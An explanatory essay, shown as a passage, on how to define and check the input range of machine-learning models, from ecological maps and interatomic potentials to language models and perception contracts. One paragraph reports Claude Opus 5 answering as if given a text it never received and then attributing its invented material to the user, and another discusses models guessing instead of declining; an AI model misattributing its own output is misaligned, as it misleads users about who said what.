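| Whole clusters held out | 0.039 | considerably larger | 0.043 |

Each estimate is about right for its own area. Publishing the error of 0.021 for the whole map would be a mistake, and an easy one to make when a world map is based on clustered samples.

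Later work supports limiting maps in this way. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026) found that cross-validation results matched a map's true accuracy more closely when the map was restricted to the area of applicability. *STeMP* (2026), a reporting protocol for such models, calls for a statement of the area to which the published performance applies.

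The boundary still depends on conventions. Taking the logarithm of a variable doesn't affect a random forest's predictions, but it can greatly change the area of applicability. A single isolated training site can bring its surroundings into the area, so *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) also counts how many training points lie within the threshold.

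The threshold has changed since the 2020 preprint. *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage* (2026) describes the newer rule, which uses the largest cross-validated index that isn't an outlier, where an outlier is a value more than 1.5 times the interquartile range above the upper quartile. If the values were normally distributed, the old rule would exclude 5% of the training sites and the new one about 0.4%. With the same model and data, the new rule would therefore include some places that the old one left out.

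### The extrapolation grade in materials science

An interatomic potential is a formula that gives the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each atom from their positions. Quantum-mechanical calculations are more accurate but too slow for long simulations, so researchers fit potentials to a limited number of quantum results. During a simulation, the atoms may move into an arrangement unlike any in the training data.

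*Active Learning of Linearly Parametrized Interatomic Potentials* (Podryabinkin and Shapeev, 2016) introduced a test for extrapolation. In its potentials, the energy is a weighted sum of m features of the arrangement of atoms. An algorithm picks the m training arrangements whose features form a square matrix A with the largest possible determinant, so that they span the most volume. The extrapolation grade γ of a new arrangement with features b is the largest absolute value in c = bA⁻¹.

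With two features, the chosen arrangements might be (2, 0) and (0, 2). A new arrangement at (1, 1) is half of the first plus half of the second, so its grade is 0.5. One at (3, 1) is 1.5 times the first plus half of the second, so its grade is 1.5. If the energies of the chosen arrangements are E₁ and E₂, a linear potential that fits them exactly predicts 1.5E₁ + 0.5E₂ for (3, 1), which multiplies any error in E₁ by 1.5. A grade of at most 1 counts as interpolation, because the prediction doesn't magnify any of the reference energies.

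The simulation program computes the grade at every step from the atoms' positions alone. When the grade exceeds a threshold, the program pauses, runs a quantum calculation for the new arrangement, adds the result to the training data, refits the potential and continues.

In tests on lithium, the force error in electronvolts per ångström (a unit of atomic-scale force) was between 0.04 and 0.22 times the grade for 95% of arrangements, so the grade predicts the error to within a factor of about five. Raising the threshold from 1 to 2 reduced the number of quantum calculations from 3,712 to 873 and increased the average force error only from 0.015 to 0.016.

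A potential trained only on solid lithium at 300 kelvin had an error of 0.016 on the solid and 12.1 on the liquid. Training on arrangements from a simulation that included melting reduced the error on the liquid to 0.062 but raised the error on the solid to 0.030. In a separate test at the melting temperature, simulations with a potential that was not retrained reached a physically impossible state about every 15 picoseconds. With the grade and automatic retraining, Podryabinkin and Shapeev simulated half a microsecond without a failure, using about 50 additional quantum calculations.

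A high grade doesn't always mean a large error. In tests on copper, Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and colleagues (2022), in *Active learning strategies for atomic cluster expansion models*, found no large errors at low grades, but some arrangements with high grades had small errors. Errors stayed modest at grades around 10, so a limit of 1 is cautious for copper. Mixed training data can make the grade wrong in both directions. *Model Accuracy and Data Heterogeneity Shape Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) reports that a grade computed from a combined data set flagged some familiar atoms as unfamiliar and missed some unfamiliar ones.

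A grade for a whole arrangement of atoms can also miss a few unusual atoms among many ordinary ones. *Small-Cell-Based Fast Active Learning of Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025) explains that grading each atom's neighbourhood makes the test more sensitive.

### Potentials for most of the periodic table

Newer potentials are large neural networks that cover most chemical elements. *A latent-space extrapolation grade built into graph atomic cluster expansion foundation potentials* (Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz, 2026) presents a grade for them that resembles the feature-distance detectors for images. The grade is the Mahalanobis distance from an atom's features to the nearest cluster of training atoms of the same element, divided by a limit for that cluster.

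The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and the force error. The correlation is 1 if the measure ranks the atoms in the same order as their errors, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. All values use averages over each atom and its neighbours.

| Measure | Held-out data from the training collection | A different collection | Detects stretched crystals |
|---|---|---|---|
| New grade, features from the last hidden layer | 0.33 | 0.59 | yes |
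| New grade, features from earlier in the network | 0.51 | 0.65 | no |
| New grade, rescaled version of those earlier features | 0.50 | 0.62 | yes |
| Determinant-based grade, same rescaled features | 0.43 | 0.61 | yes |
| Disagreement among three separately trained models | 0.69 | 0.80 | yes |

The last hidden layer effectively describes an atom's surroundings with at most 17 numbers. Seven neighbours have 18 independent coordinates, so different arrangements can have the same features, much as dogs and cats did in the image classifier. The features from earlier in the network gave the best correlations of any grade, but they failed on crystals whose atoms had been pulled apart, because the features approached zero as the neighbours moved away, and zero lay in the middle of the training data. The team therefore chose the rescaled features, despite their slightly lower correlations.

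Comparing three models predicted errors best, but it takes three times as much computation. Like Rejectron, it measures how much the data leave the prediction undetermined, rather than the distance from the data.

### One distance and four definitions

Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, wanted a method that works for many kinds of model. They estimate the density of the training data by placing a bump on each example and adding the bumps up. Their dissimilarity score d is 0 where the training data are densest and 1 where the estimated density is zero. An input is inside the domain if d is below a threshold, which they choose to match one of four definitions:

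- experts consider the material chemically similar to the training materials;
- the error of the individual prediction is smaller than a baseline error for always guessing the average;
- a group of predictions with similar values of d has a smaller typical error than always guessing the average;
- the model's uncertainty estimates for such a group are more accurate than a simple baseline.

For a random forest that predicts the strength of steel, the thresholds on d were about 1.00 for the definitions based on chemistry and individual errors, 0.85 for group errors and 0.65 for uncertainty estimates. A steel with d = 0.9 is therefore inside the domain under only the first two definitions. At d = 0.75, only the definition based on uncertainty estimates excludes a steel.

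Group errors gave the best results, with perfect separation in 16 of the 20 combinations of data set and model. But each combination had only ten groups, and the team chose the threshold on those same groups, which they acknowledge can lead to overfitting.

For individual errors, they report good scores in 18 of the 20 combinations. The score combines the share of accepted predictions that are good with the share of good predictions that are accepted. But in seven combinations, the best threshold accepted almost every prediction. For the steel model, 64% of all predictions were good, and so were 64% of the accepted ones. The resulting score of 0.78 looks respectable, although the threshold did not raise the share of good predictions. A stricter threshold could have raised it, so the underlying score d still carried some information.

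Distance also became less useful as the error limit became stricter. On an artificial data set, 93% of accepted predictions were better than the baseline. When the limit was a hundred times stricter, 19% of accepted predictions met it. Distance from the data can help identify very bad predictions, but it is much worse at separating good predictions from excellent ones.

*Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance* (2024) applies the method to models of 33 materials properties. Each prediction comes with two labels, one based on group errors and one on uncertainty estimates, so a user can see when the two differ.

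### Differences from images and text

The chemical model that Sahigara and colleagues tested has only five descriptors, and the simulated maps have 19 climate variables. Each of these describes something relevant, so distances between inputs mean more than distances between raw pixels do in image recognition. Schultz and colleagues found that their method worked best with 50 features or fewer, and they did not test it on images or text. They suggest using a neural network's internal features for those, but the results for the large interatomic potentials show that the choice of features matters a lot.

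Materials scientists also have a trusted reference calculation, so when the extrapolation grade is high, a program can compute the correct forces without human help. A chemist can test a molecule in the laboratory and an ecologist can visit a site, though both take longer. A person has to label an unfamiliar photograph.

Some of the methods still apply to cheques. If a bank's training data contain many cheques from each customer, random cross-validation will underestimate the error for new customers, just as it did for places far from the sampled clusters. Holding out all of a customer's cheques together would give a fairer estimate. The bank could also copy the procedure for unfamiliar atoms by sending unfamiliar cheques to a clerk and adding the clerk's answers to the training data. This would correct errors only on cheques that the membership test rejects.

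## What is the input range of a model trained on much of the internet?

Users of a chemical model like the one Sahigara and colleagues tested can look through a list of its training chemicals. A large language model, like Drexler's translation service, accepts any string, and few people outside the company that trained it know which texts it learned from.

The model card for OpenAI's *gpt-oss*, a language model that anyone can download, gives a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. That allows about 10⁵³⁰³ different prompts of 1,000 tokens, whereas a training text of ten trillion tokens contains at most 10¹³ passages of that length. Practically every long prompt is therefore a new string, but few are about a new subject, because people have written online about almost everything a user might ask. Whether a prompt counts as new depends on how prompts are classified, just as the bank's Good–Turing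 estimate depends on what counts as a kind of cheque.

### What developers disclose

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss but not its training text. The model card describes the text as trillions of tokens "with a focus on STEM, coding, and general knowledge", and says that OpenAI filtered out harmful material, especially on hazardous biology, and that the model's knowledge ends in June 2024. The cutoff date is the most useful of these facts for a caller, who can tell that an event from July 2024 is outside the data and describe it in the prompt.

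*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they publish about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, which added questions about data acquisition and included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But training data was among the subjects companies published least about. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, calls the entire industry "systemically opaque" about training data and notes that Meta released no technical report for its Llama 4 model.

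The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025), which the Commission calls a "common minimal baseline", has fields for the provider, the model, the types of data and their overall size. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, the template should help providers meet their disclosure obligations, which is different from telling callers when to rely on a model.

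A summary of the training data can't serve as an input specification. A caller might learn from it that a model was trained on web pages in Portuguese, but not whether the model can translate a Portuguese lease correctly. More detail would help only up to a point. Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set by following a much fuller description of how ImageNet's makers had collected their photographs, and classifiers still did worse on it than on the original.

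### Tokens missing from the training text

The clearest gaps in a language model's training data are individual tokens that rarely appear in it. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary before the model processes it. Most developers create this vocabulary by byte-pair encoding. This method starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a sample of text, adding each merged pair to the vocabulary until it is large enough. If the sample differs from the model's training text, a string can be common enough in the sample to become a token but almost absent from the training text.

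*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) found such under-trained tokens by examining the models' weights. Many training programs shrink all weights slightly at every step. A token that never occurs gets no updates to offset this, so its embedding ends up near zero. In OLMo, an open model with known token counts, the size of a token's embedding closely tracked how often the token occurred in training. Land and Bartolo then tested the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary with prompts that would make a model repeat an ordinary token. They counted a token as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1% in every prompt. Typically, 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary qualified.

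Three of the models show the effect of a mismatch between the tokenizer's training text and the model's. GPT-J, which used the older GPT-2's tokenizer but different training data, had 200 under-trained tokens among about 1,000 candidates. The largest GPT-2 model tested had 67. GPT-NeoX, whose developers used the same text collection for the tokenizer and the model, had 10.

Several of these tokens in the vocabulary of StarCoder2, a model for writing code, come from one document that demonstrated how long a Java variable name can be. *From Where Words Come* (2026) attributes 44% of the under-trained tokens in a smaller StarCoder2 model to variable names and their parts, and suggests giving large code collections less influence on the tokenizer.

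Newer models still have trouble with unusual tokens. Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", and it returned a different word, in Malayalam. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, tested whether each of ten models could repeat every token in its vocabulary, spell it and count its characters. Between 12% and 20% of the tokens failed at least one of the three tests. These figures aren't comparable with Land and Bartolo's 0.1% to 1%, because a model may misspell even a token that appeared often in its training data.

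In one example, a model correctly described an icon library when asked about "fort awesome", but described a game about building forts when asked about "fortawesome", which is a single token. Tang and colleagues split such tokens into smaller ones that spell the same text. This fixed 85% of the failing tokens without changing the model or the text of the prompt. Whether a prompt is within a model's range can therefore depend on how its text is split into tokens, which the caller never sees. It also depends on the model. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 failed on 22,026 tokens and the 70-billion version on 15,878, although they share a vocabulary.

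A prompt can also be unusual even when all its tokens are ordinary. In *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, Hruss (2026) sent Claude Opus 5 a message that introduced a text but ended without including it. The model responded as if it had received the text, and later attributed the material it had invented to the user.

### Common and rare tasks

Far more text is rare in the training data than missing from it. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that language models would be more accurate when a task is common or its right answer is probable text, even if the task has a fixed rule. They reasoned that these models first learn to predict the next word of internet text.

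"Embers of Autoregression" uses the shift cipher as its main example. This cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. Decoding a shift of 12 is no harder in principle than decoding a shift of 13, but the shift of 13 is over 100 times more common online. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when it was encoded with a shift of 13. When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". It could also multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but made a mistake when multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31.

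| Task for GPT-4 | Favourable case | Accuracy | Unfavourable case | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | Answer is a probable sentence | 51% | Answer is an improbable series of words | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Answer is a probable sentence | 97% | Answer is an improbable series of words | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Most common version of the rules | 42% | Rare version | 23% |
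| Encode with a shift of 13 | Input is a probable sentence | 21% | Input is an improbable series of words | 11% |

OpenAI then trained a model called o1 to reason step by step before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that it did about equally well on common and rare versions of the tasks. For example, its accuracy was 100% when it formed acronyms from the first letter of each word and 99.9% when it used the second. But the gap returned when the researchers made the tasks harder, for instance by asking it to sort words that all began with "i" into reverse alphabetical order. Accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

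Both models are old, so these percentages don't describe current ones. But the 2024 results suggest that an easy test can mislead a developer, because a model that scores nearly perfectly on both versions of a task may still be less reliable on harder examples of the rare version.

A caller can sometimes compensate for a task's rarity in the training data by explaining the task. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a method that automatically writes instructions for a task. On shift ciphers, the method improved accuracy more for rare shifts than for common ones, possibly because the instructions explained that the alphabet starts again after Z. Whether a task falls inside a language model's reliable region can therefore depend on the prompt.

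### Rare answers and repeated attempts

A model may also need several attempts to produce an answer that is rare in its data. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies this for best-of-N, a method that draws N answers from a model and keeps the best one. If a model answers correctly once in 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one correct answer is about 1% with 10 attempts, 63% with 1,000, and more than 99% with 5,000. Best-of-N works only if a person or program can recognise the correct answer.

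Chen and colleagues say a model has good coverage if few answers in the data distribution are much less probable under the model. An answer is uncovered at N if the model gives it a probability at least N times lower than the data distribution does. An answer with a probability of 10% in the data and 0.01% under the model has a ratio of 1,000, so it is uncovered at N = 100 but covered at N = 10,000. They prove that best-of-N succeeds when coverage is good and fails when it is poor.

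They also prove that learning to predict the next token tends to produce good coverage of whatever the training text covers. They assume that the text already contains good answers to the task with some minimum probability, and see little hope for the method otherwise. Developers generally can't measure coverage directly, because it depends on the unknown probabilities of the data distribution. They therefore can't use this definition to write down a model's range, but it does explain why the range grows when a caller can make more attempts.

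For simple artificial tasks, a program can compute a boundary for the input range from the training data alone. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) defines one by substitution. Suppose a data set gives the same birthplace and profession for "Anna's mother" and "Ben's aunt". A learner might treat the two phrases as interchangeable and infer the employer of Ben's aunt from that of Anna's mother. An input is covered if a chain of such substitutions connects it to a training example. A stricter version requires the phrases to agree in at least k examples. In every version, a single disagreement rules out the substitution.

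The team trained small models on random facts about 50 symbols, so that only substitution could help with new inputs. On inputs outside the boundary, accuracy stayed at the chance level of 2% however long training lasted. Inside it, the models learned an input sooner when more examples supported the substitution. The boundary is close to an input specification derived from data, but the method needs the whole data set, inputs of a fixed length and answers of one token. Chang and colleagues also describe other ways to generalise, such as using a rule like a + b = b + a, which could give correct answers outside the boundary.

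### New combinations of familiar steps

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that write out their reasoning can combine familiar steps in a new way. They trained small models on two operations. The first shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The second moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA.

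Two operations can be applied in a row in four ways, if repeats are allowed. The training data contained three of these, with the intermediate results written out, and on those three the models reproduced the whole solution exactly in 100% of cases. On the fourth, which moves the first letter to the end twice, they did so in 0.01% of cases. They wrote the intermediate steps correctly but got the final answer wrong. Models trained only on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters.

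The models quickly learned the missing combination when the researchers added it as about 0.015% of the data. In another test, models that had learned the two operations in one order were given the opposite order. They always gave the right answer, because both orders produce the same result, but they wrote the steps in the wrong order.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is unreliable outside the training distribution, and they support this with a theorem. Under the theorem, the error on new inputs is at most the training error plus a term that grows with the total variation distance between the training and test distributions. In the test with the fourth combination, no test prompt could have come from the training distribution, so this distance is 1, the maximum. Any error rate, including zero, is then consistent with the theorem, so it can't explain the failure.

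The more serious objection is that small models may not represent large ones. The models trained from scratch had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters, and their training data contained only letter puzzles. Three combinations give a model little evidence that any operation can follow any other, whereas internet text combines steps in many more ways, in recipes, programs and proofs. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their puzzles lack the variety of natural language. But they found similar trends after fine-tuning two existing models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, so the effect isn't limited to models trained only on puzzles.

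Other experiments have had more mixed results. *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training* (2025) reports that models generalise better when trained on written steps than when trained on answers alone. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026), models that answered without writing out steps got 70% to 100% of new combinations right in some settings and almost none in others. These models did well when a new combination gave the same results as a familiar one for many inputs.

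*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter model on 500 new two-step programs, with 64 attempts at each. The model solved 25.1% of them when its one-step training had included the outer step (the one applied last) and 13.2% when it hadn't. Familiar steps therefore help with new combinations but don't guarantee success.

### A proof that nobody had written

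In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Lean checks that each step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results, as Yates explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (2026). The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the proof the day after the announcement, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

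The training text can't have contained this proof, because nobody had one, but the question was familiar because many books and web pages state the hypothesis. A membership test that compared prompts with the training text would have accepted a request to prove it, even if the request went to a much weaker model. With an under-trained token, the task of repeating a string is trivial, but the model fails because the input is unfamiliar.

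Whether the proof lies outside the data depends on whether we compare the whole proof or its steps. The whole proof is new, but many of its steps presumably resemble steps in published mathematics. MoveTheNeedle.news reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. If the proof counts as a new combination of familiar steps, then such combinations can settle a question that had been open for 167 years, and the failures of Zhao's small models don't set a limit for large ones. "Inside the data" would then also exclude very little.

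However, this one proof shows only that a model can help with a problem of this difficulty, not how often it fails on others. Mathematicians can also use an unreliable model safely because Lean rejects faulty steps. In terms of Meyer's contracts, Lean checks the postcondition. A caller with such a checker can try any input and discard wrong answers, so a precondition mainly saves time. The translation of a lease has no comparable checker, so its caller still needs to know when to rely on the model.

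### Guessing instead of declining

A digit recogniser must choose one of ten digits, but a language model can write that it doesn't know. If it did so whenever it would otherwise be wrong, callers would need a written input range much less.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model guessed at, out of those it failed to answer correctly. In the firm's autumn 2026 tests, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

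Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. Of the other 400, the first answers 236 wrongly (a rate of 59%) and declines 164, so about 28% of its answers are wrong. The second answers 16 wrongly (a rate of 4%) and declines the rest, so 2.6% of its answers are wrong. A caller therefore has much better reason to rely on an answer from the second model.

The rate can also improve when a model is too cautious. If the first model also declined 200 of the questions it would have answered correctly, its rate would fall from 59% to 39%, although it would still give 236 wrong answers. These refusals are false exclusions, so a caller needs to see the share of correct answers alongside the rate. The published rates cover only questions, and declining a question about a date is easier to test than stopping halfway through a long programming task.

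### Tracing answers to training text

When the training text is public, a user can look for the source of an answer. OLMoTrace, a tool that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, helps users do this for the institute's OLMo models. It searches several trillion tokens of training text for passages that match parts of an answer word for word. It highlights long, distinctive matches and shows the documents that contain them.

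The search takes seconds because the institute prepared an index in advance. The index lists every position in the training text, sorted by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words by their letters. To look up a phrase, a program compares it with the text at the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain it, and repeats this on the other half. Searching four trillion positions takes about 42 comparisons.

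A user who asks for the date of a treaty can use the tool to check whether the model's sentence appears in the training text. But a match doesn't establish that the training text caused the answer or that the sentence is true. The lack of a match is hard to interpret, because a correct paraphrase, an invented fact and a new proof may all lack long matches. A developer could use the tool to select answers for a person to check, but it works only after the model has answered, so it can't replace a precondition.

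Few callers can do even this, since only developers with access to the training text can build such an index. Word-for-word search would also miss subliminal learning, in which the training text never mentions the trait the model acquires.

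## What would a usable written envelope have to contain?

A tool like OLMoTrace helps only after a model has produced an output. Integrators, the engineers who build other people's components into larger systems, have to make several decisions before then. For example, the integrator of a bank's cheque reader must decide whether the digit recogniser suits the bank's cheques, which images should go to a clerk instead, how many errors to plan for, and when to test again. Each item in the table supports at least one of these decisions.

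| Item in the envelope | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Named conditions and their joint limits | The bank allows thin pens and pale ink, and the recogniser misses strokes that are both thin and pale |
| Capture and processing of the input | A new scanner reverses light and dark, and accuracy collapses |
| A membership test that the caller can run, with its false-exclusion rate and its false-admission rate for listed kinds of outside input | Letters come back as digits, or clerks get far more work than planned |
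| Error in each region, with sample sizes | A good average hides a kind of cheque that the recogniser often misreads |
| The assumed mix of inputs | The bank applies the average to a branch with different customers |
| Behaviour outside the envelope | Other software treats a meaningless digit as a reading |
| Version and period of validity | The bank relies on test results for a program it no longer runs |
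| What the developers left uncharacterized | The bank assumes that an untested case is safe because no rule forbids it |

### Conditions that can turn out false

A condition is useful only if somebody can tell when an input breaks it. For example, "a line between 0.3 and 1.5 millimetres wide" is more useful than "normal handwriting", which excludes nothing definite. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) applied a similar standard in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, their survey of research on cyber-physical systems, which are software-controlled machines such as cars and drones. They counted an assumption only if it could be false, so they left out statements like "we assume the environment behaves reasonably".

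A survey of 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024 extracted 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions behind them. It labelled each assumption by subject, and only 8.5% of the labels concerned sensing or perception, compared with 53.8% for the mathematical model of the system. Assumptions about neural networks were also rare, and most papers treated a network like any other function. These shares don't show how many papers needed an assumption about perception and omitted it, since a theorem about a system without a camera needs none. But the survey found few assumptions about sensing even where a guarantee depended directly on the quality of the measurements.

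One paper in the survey states such an assumption exactly. Its safety guarantee holds if at most k of any m consecutive measurements are missing. If k = 2 and m = 10, a program can count the missing measurements and raise an alarm when a third is missing from any 10 in a row. Li and colleagues recommend that researchers describe and test the limits of sensing and perception, specify their assumptions about neural networks, report uncertainty in a structured way, and state when a guarantee depends on the system's starting state.

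Conditions on capture and processing need the same precision. "Centred in the grid" could mean the middle of the digit's outline or its centre of gravity. Developers can avoid this ambiguity by supplying the processing program alongside the component and naming its version in the envelope. This would also keep the exact processing steps from being lost, as MNIST's were.

Conformal calibration gives only an average false-exclusion rate for the membership test, so developers should also report the rate for each region. They should report a separate false-admission rate for each kind of outside input they have tested.

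### Error by region

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, show that an average can hide large differences between conditions. They tested an object detector on street photographs and sorted the results by weather and time of day. The table gives the results for detecting people.

| Situation | People in the photographs | People detected | Share detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65% |
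| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 23% |

Fewer than one in a thousand of the people were in fog at dawn or dusk, so the failures there hardly affect the average. With only 22 people, the 95% confidence interval for the share detected runs from about 8% to 45%, and it may be wider because several of the 22 may have been in the same photograph. Herd and colleagues treat this mainly as a need for more data. But even 45% is far below 65%, so the results already suggest a weakness.

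Their framework estimates the share detected as (r + 2a)/(n + 2), where r is the number detected out of n, and a is the share one would expect without any data. With a = 0.5, the estimate for fog at dawn or dusk is 6/24, or 25%. The photographs contained only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. The formula gives 1/3 for that situation, which is more sensible than concluding from one truck that the detector never works. But this estimate depends almost entirely on a, and would be 7% with a = 0.1 and 60% with a = 0.9. An envelope should therefore give the counts, here 0 of 1, as well as any estimate.

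The envelope should also explain how to tell which region an input belongs to. Suppose someone mislabels 1% of the clear daytime results as fog at dawn. That adds about 42 people to the foggy group, including 28 the detector found, and the share detected in fog appears to rise from 23% to about 51%. Herd and colleagues tested this kind of mislabelling and concluded that it mainly makes the separate estimates less distinct, without making them falsely precise. But in this example the estimate more than doubles and appears better supported, because it now rests on 64 people instead of 22.

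### A changed mix of inputs

The average error in a new place depends on the mix of inputs there, as with the runway detector in fog. It equals Σ q_k e_k, where q_k is the share of inputs from region k and e_k is the error rate in that region.

The detector missed 35% of people in clear daylight and 77% in fog at dawn or dusk. Suppose a car meets people only in these two conditions. In a town where 1% of those people are in fog, the detector misses 0.99 × 35% + 0.01 × 77%, or about 35%. In a harbour town where 20% are in fog, it misses 0.8 × 35% + 0.2 × 77%, or about 43%. The harbour town's figure is uncertain because the fog sample is small. If the true miss rate in fog is between 55% and 92%, the harbour town's overall miss rate is between 39% and 46%.

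The same formula gives the range of mixes an integrator can accept. To keep the average below 40%, the share of people in fog must stay below (40 − 35)/(77 − 35), or about 12%. An integrator who has only the overall average can't calculate any of this. The limit again holds only if the error rate within each region stays the same, which is less likely if the regions are broad.

Herd and colleagues likewise weight each situation by how often it is expected to occur. Their weighted average for people was 65.32%, identical to the simple average, because they took the weights from the same photographs. But its uncertainty was about 21 times that of the simple average, because it accounted for the lack of data on rare situations and doubt about how often each situation occurs.

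### Tests per region

A component with error rate p passes all n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. If developers see no failures in n tests, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is therefore about 3/n.

To claim an error rate of at most 0.1% in one cell, developers need about 3,000 tests without a failure. To claim it in each of 200 cells, they need about 600,000 tests, 60 times the number of images in the MNIST test set. In the collision-avoidance data of Stefani and colleagues, filled cells held about 300 records on average. Even if the system's advice had been right every time, 300 records would only be enough to claim an error rate of at most 1%.

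In practice, developers need more tests than this, because even a good component makes mistakes. A recogniser with a true error rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the claimed rate, would still fail at least once in about 52 of the 200 cells. One failure raises the number of tests required in that cell from 3,000 to about 4,700. The 95% confidence level also applies to each cell separately. If every cell had a true error rate just above 0.1%, about ten of the 200 would pass by luck. To be 95% confident about all the cells at once, developers need about 8,300 tests in each cell without a failure, or 1.7 million in total.

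Developers can run fewer tests if they set looser error limits for rare cells. Suppose 20 of 200 cells contain 95% of the inputs. Claiming an error rate of at most 0.1% in each of those 20 takes 60,000 tests, and claiming at most 1% in each of the other 180 takes 54,000, for a total of 114,000. The average error under this mix is then at most 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 1%, or about 0.15%. Claiming an average of at most 0.1% without separate cells takes only 3,000 tests, but that claim applies only to the mix of inputs the tests were drawn from.

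### Components that feed other components

A digit recogniser usually gets its images from another program, which finds the amount on a scanned cheque and cuts out each digit. The two programs are compatible if every image the cutting program can produce lies within the recogniser's envelope.

Suppose the recogniser needs the digit's centre to be within one pixel of the middle of the grid. If the cutter's developers promise only to get within two pixels, the integrator knows that someone must improve the cutter or test the recogniser on images that are two pixels off. If they promise instead that the cutter finds 99% of digits, the integrator can't tell whether the two programs will work together, because a detection rate can't be compared with an offset in pixels. Each envelope might be useful on its own, but both have to use the same terms before anyone can combine them.

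*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin et al., 2026) lists terms that neighbouring components should share, including object names, coordinates, units, the time an output refers to, and a measure of uncertainty. It also calls for components to report "unknown" or a degraded status when their assumptions fail, so that the next component doesn't treat an unreliable output as fact. The paper is a research agenda that argues for these interfaces but doesn't test whether they prevent failures.

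A perception contract links what a component reports to what the whole system can tolerate. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it as a rule M that assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of permitted outputs. The rule must meet two conditions for every state in a chosen safe region:

- conformance: in all the listed environments, the component's actual output lies in M(x);
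- correctness: the controller's response to any output in M(x) keeps the system in the safe region.

For example, suppose a camera system estimates the gap to the car ahead to within 15%. If the true gap is 20 metres, the estimate can be anything from 17 to 23 metres, and the car must respond safely to every estimate in that range. On the road, the controller has only the estimate. An estimate of 20 metres could come from any true gap between 17.4 and 23.5 metres, so a cautious controller acts as if the gap were 17.4 metres.

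Miao and colleagues tested this method in a driving simulator with 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. All 54 were safe with perfect perception, but 45 became unsafe with learned perception, all of them in fog or rain. Acting on the riskiest possible state made 33 of the 45 safe, and those drives took only 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception.

In the other 12, the true state fell outside the range the method had calculated from the component's output. The researchers had learned these ranges from about 5,000 recorded examples, and on test data the ranges contained the true state 91.2% of the time. If readings were independent, the ranges would contain the true state ten times in a row only about 40% of the time. The method's safety proof assumes that the ranges always contain the true state, which a finite set of examples can't guarantee.

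Developers can combine contracts even when each holds only with some probability. *ScenicProver* uses the rule that if one contract holds with probability at least p₁ and another with probability at least p₂, both hold with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1, because the chance of at least one failure can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. Two contracts at 99% therefore both hold with probability at least 98%, and twenty all hold with probability at least 80%. If two of these figures come from independent evidence and each has 99.9% confidence, the confidence in the combined figure is 99.9% × 99.9%, or about 99.8%.

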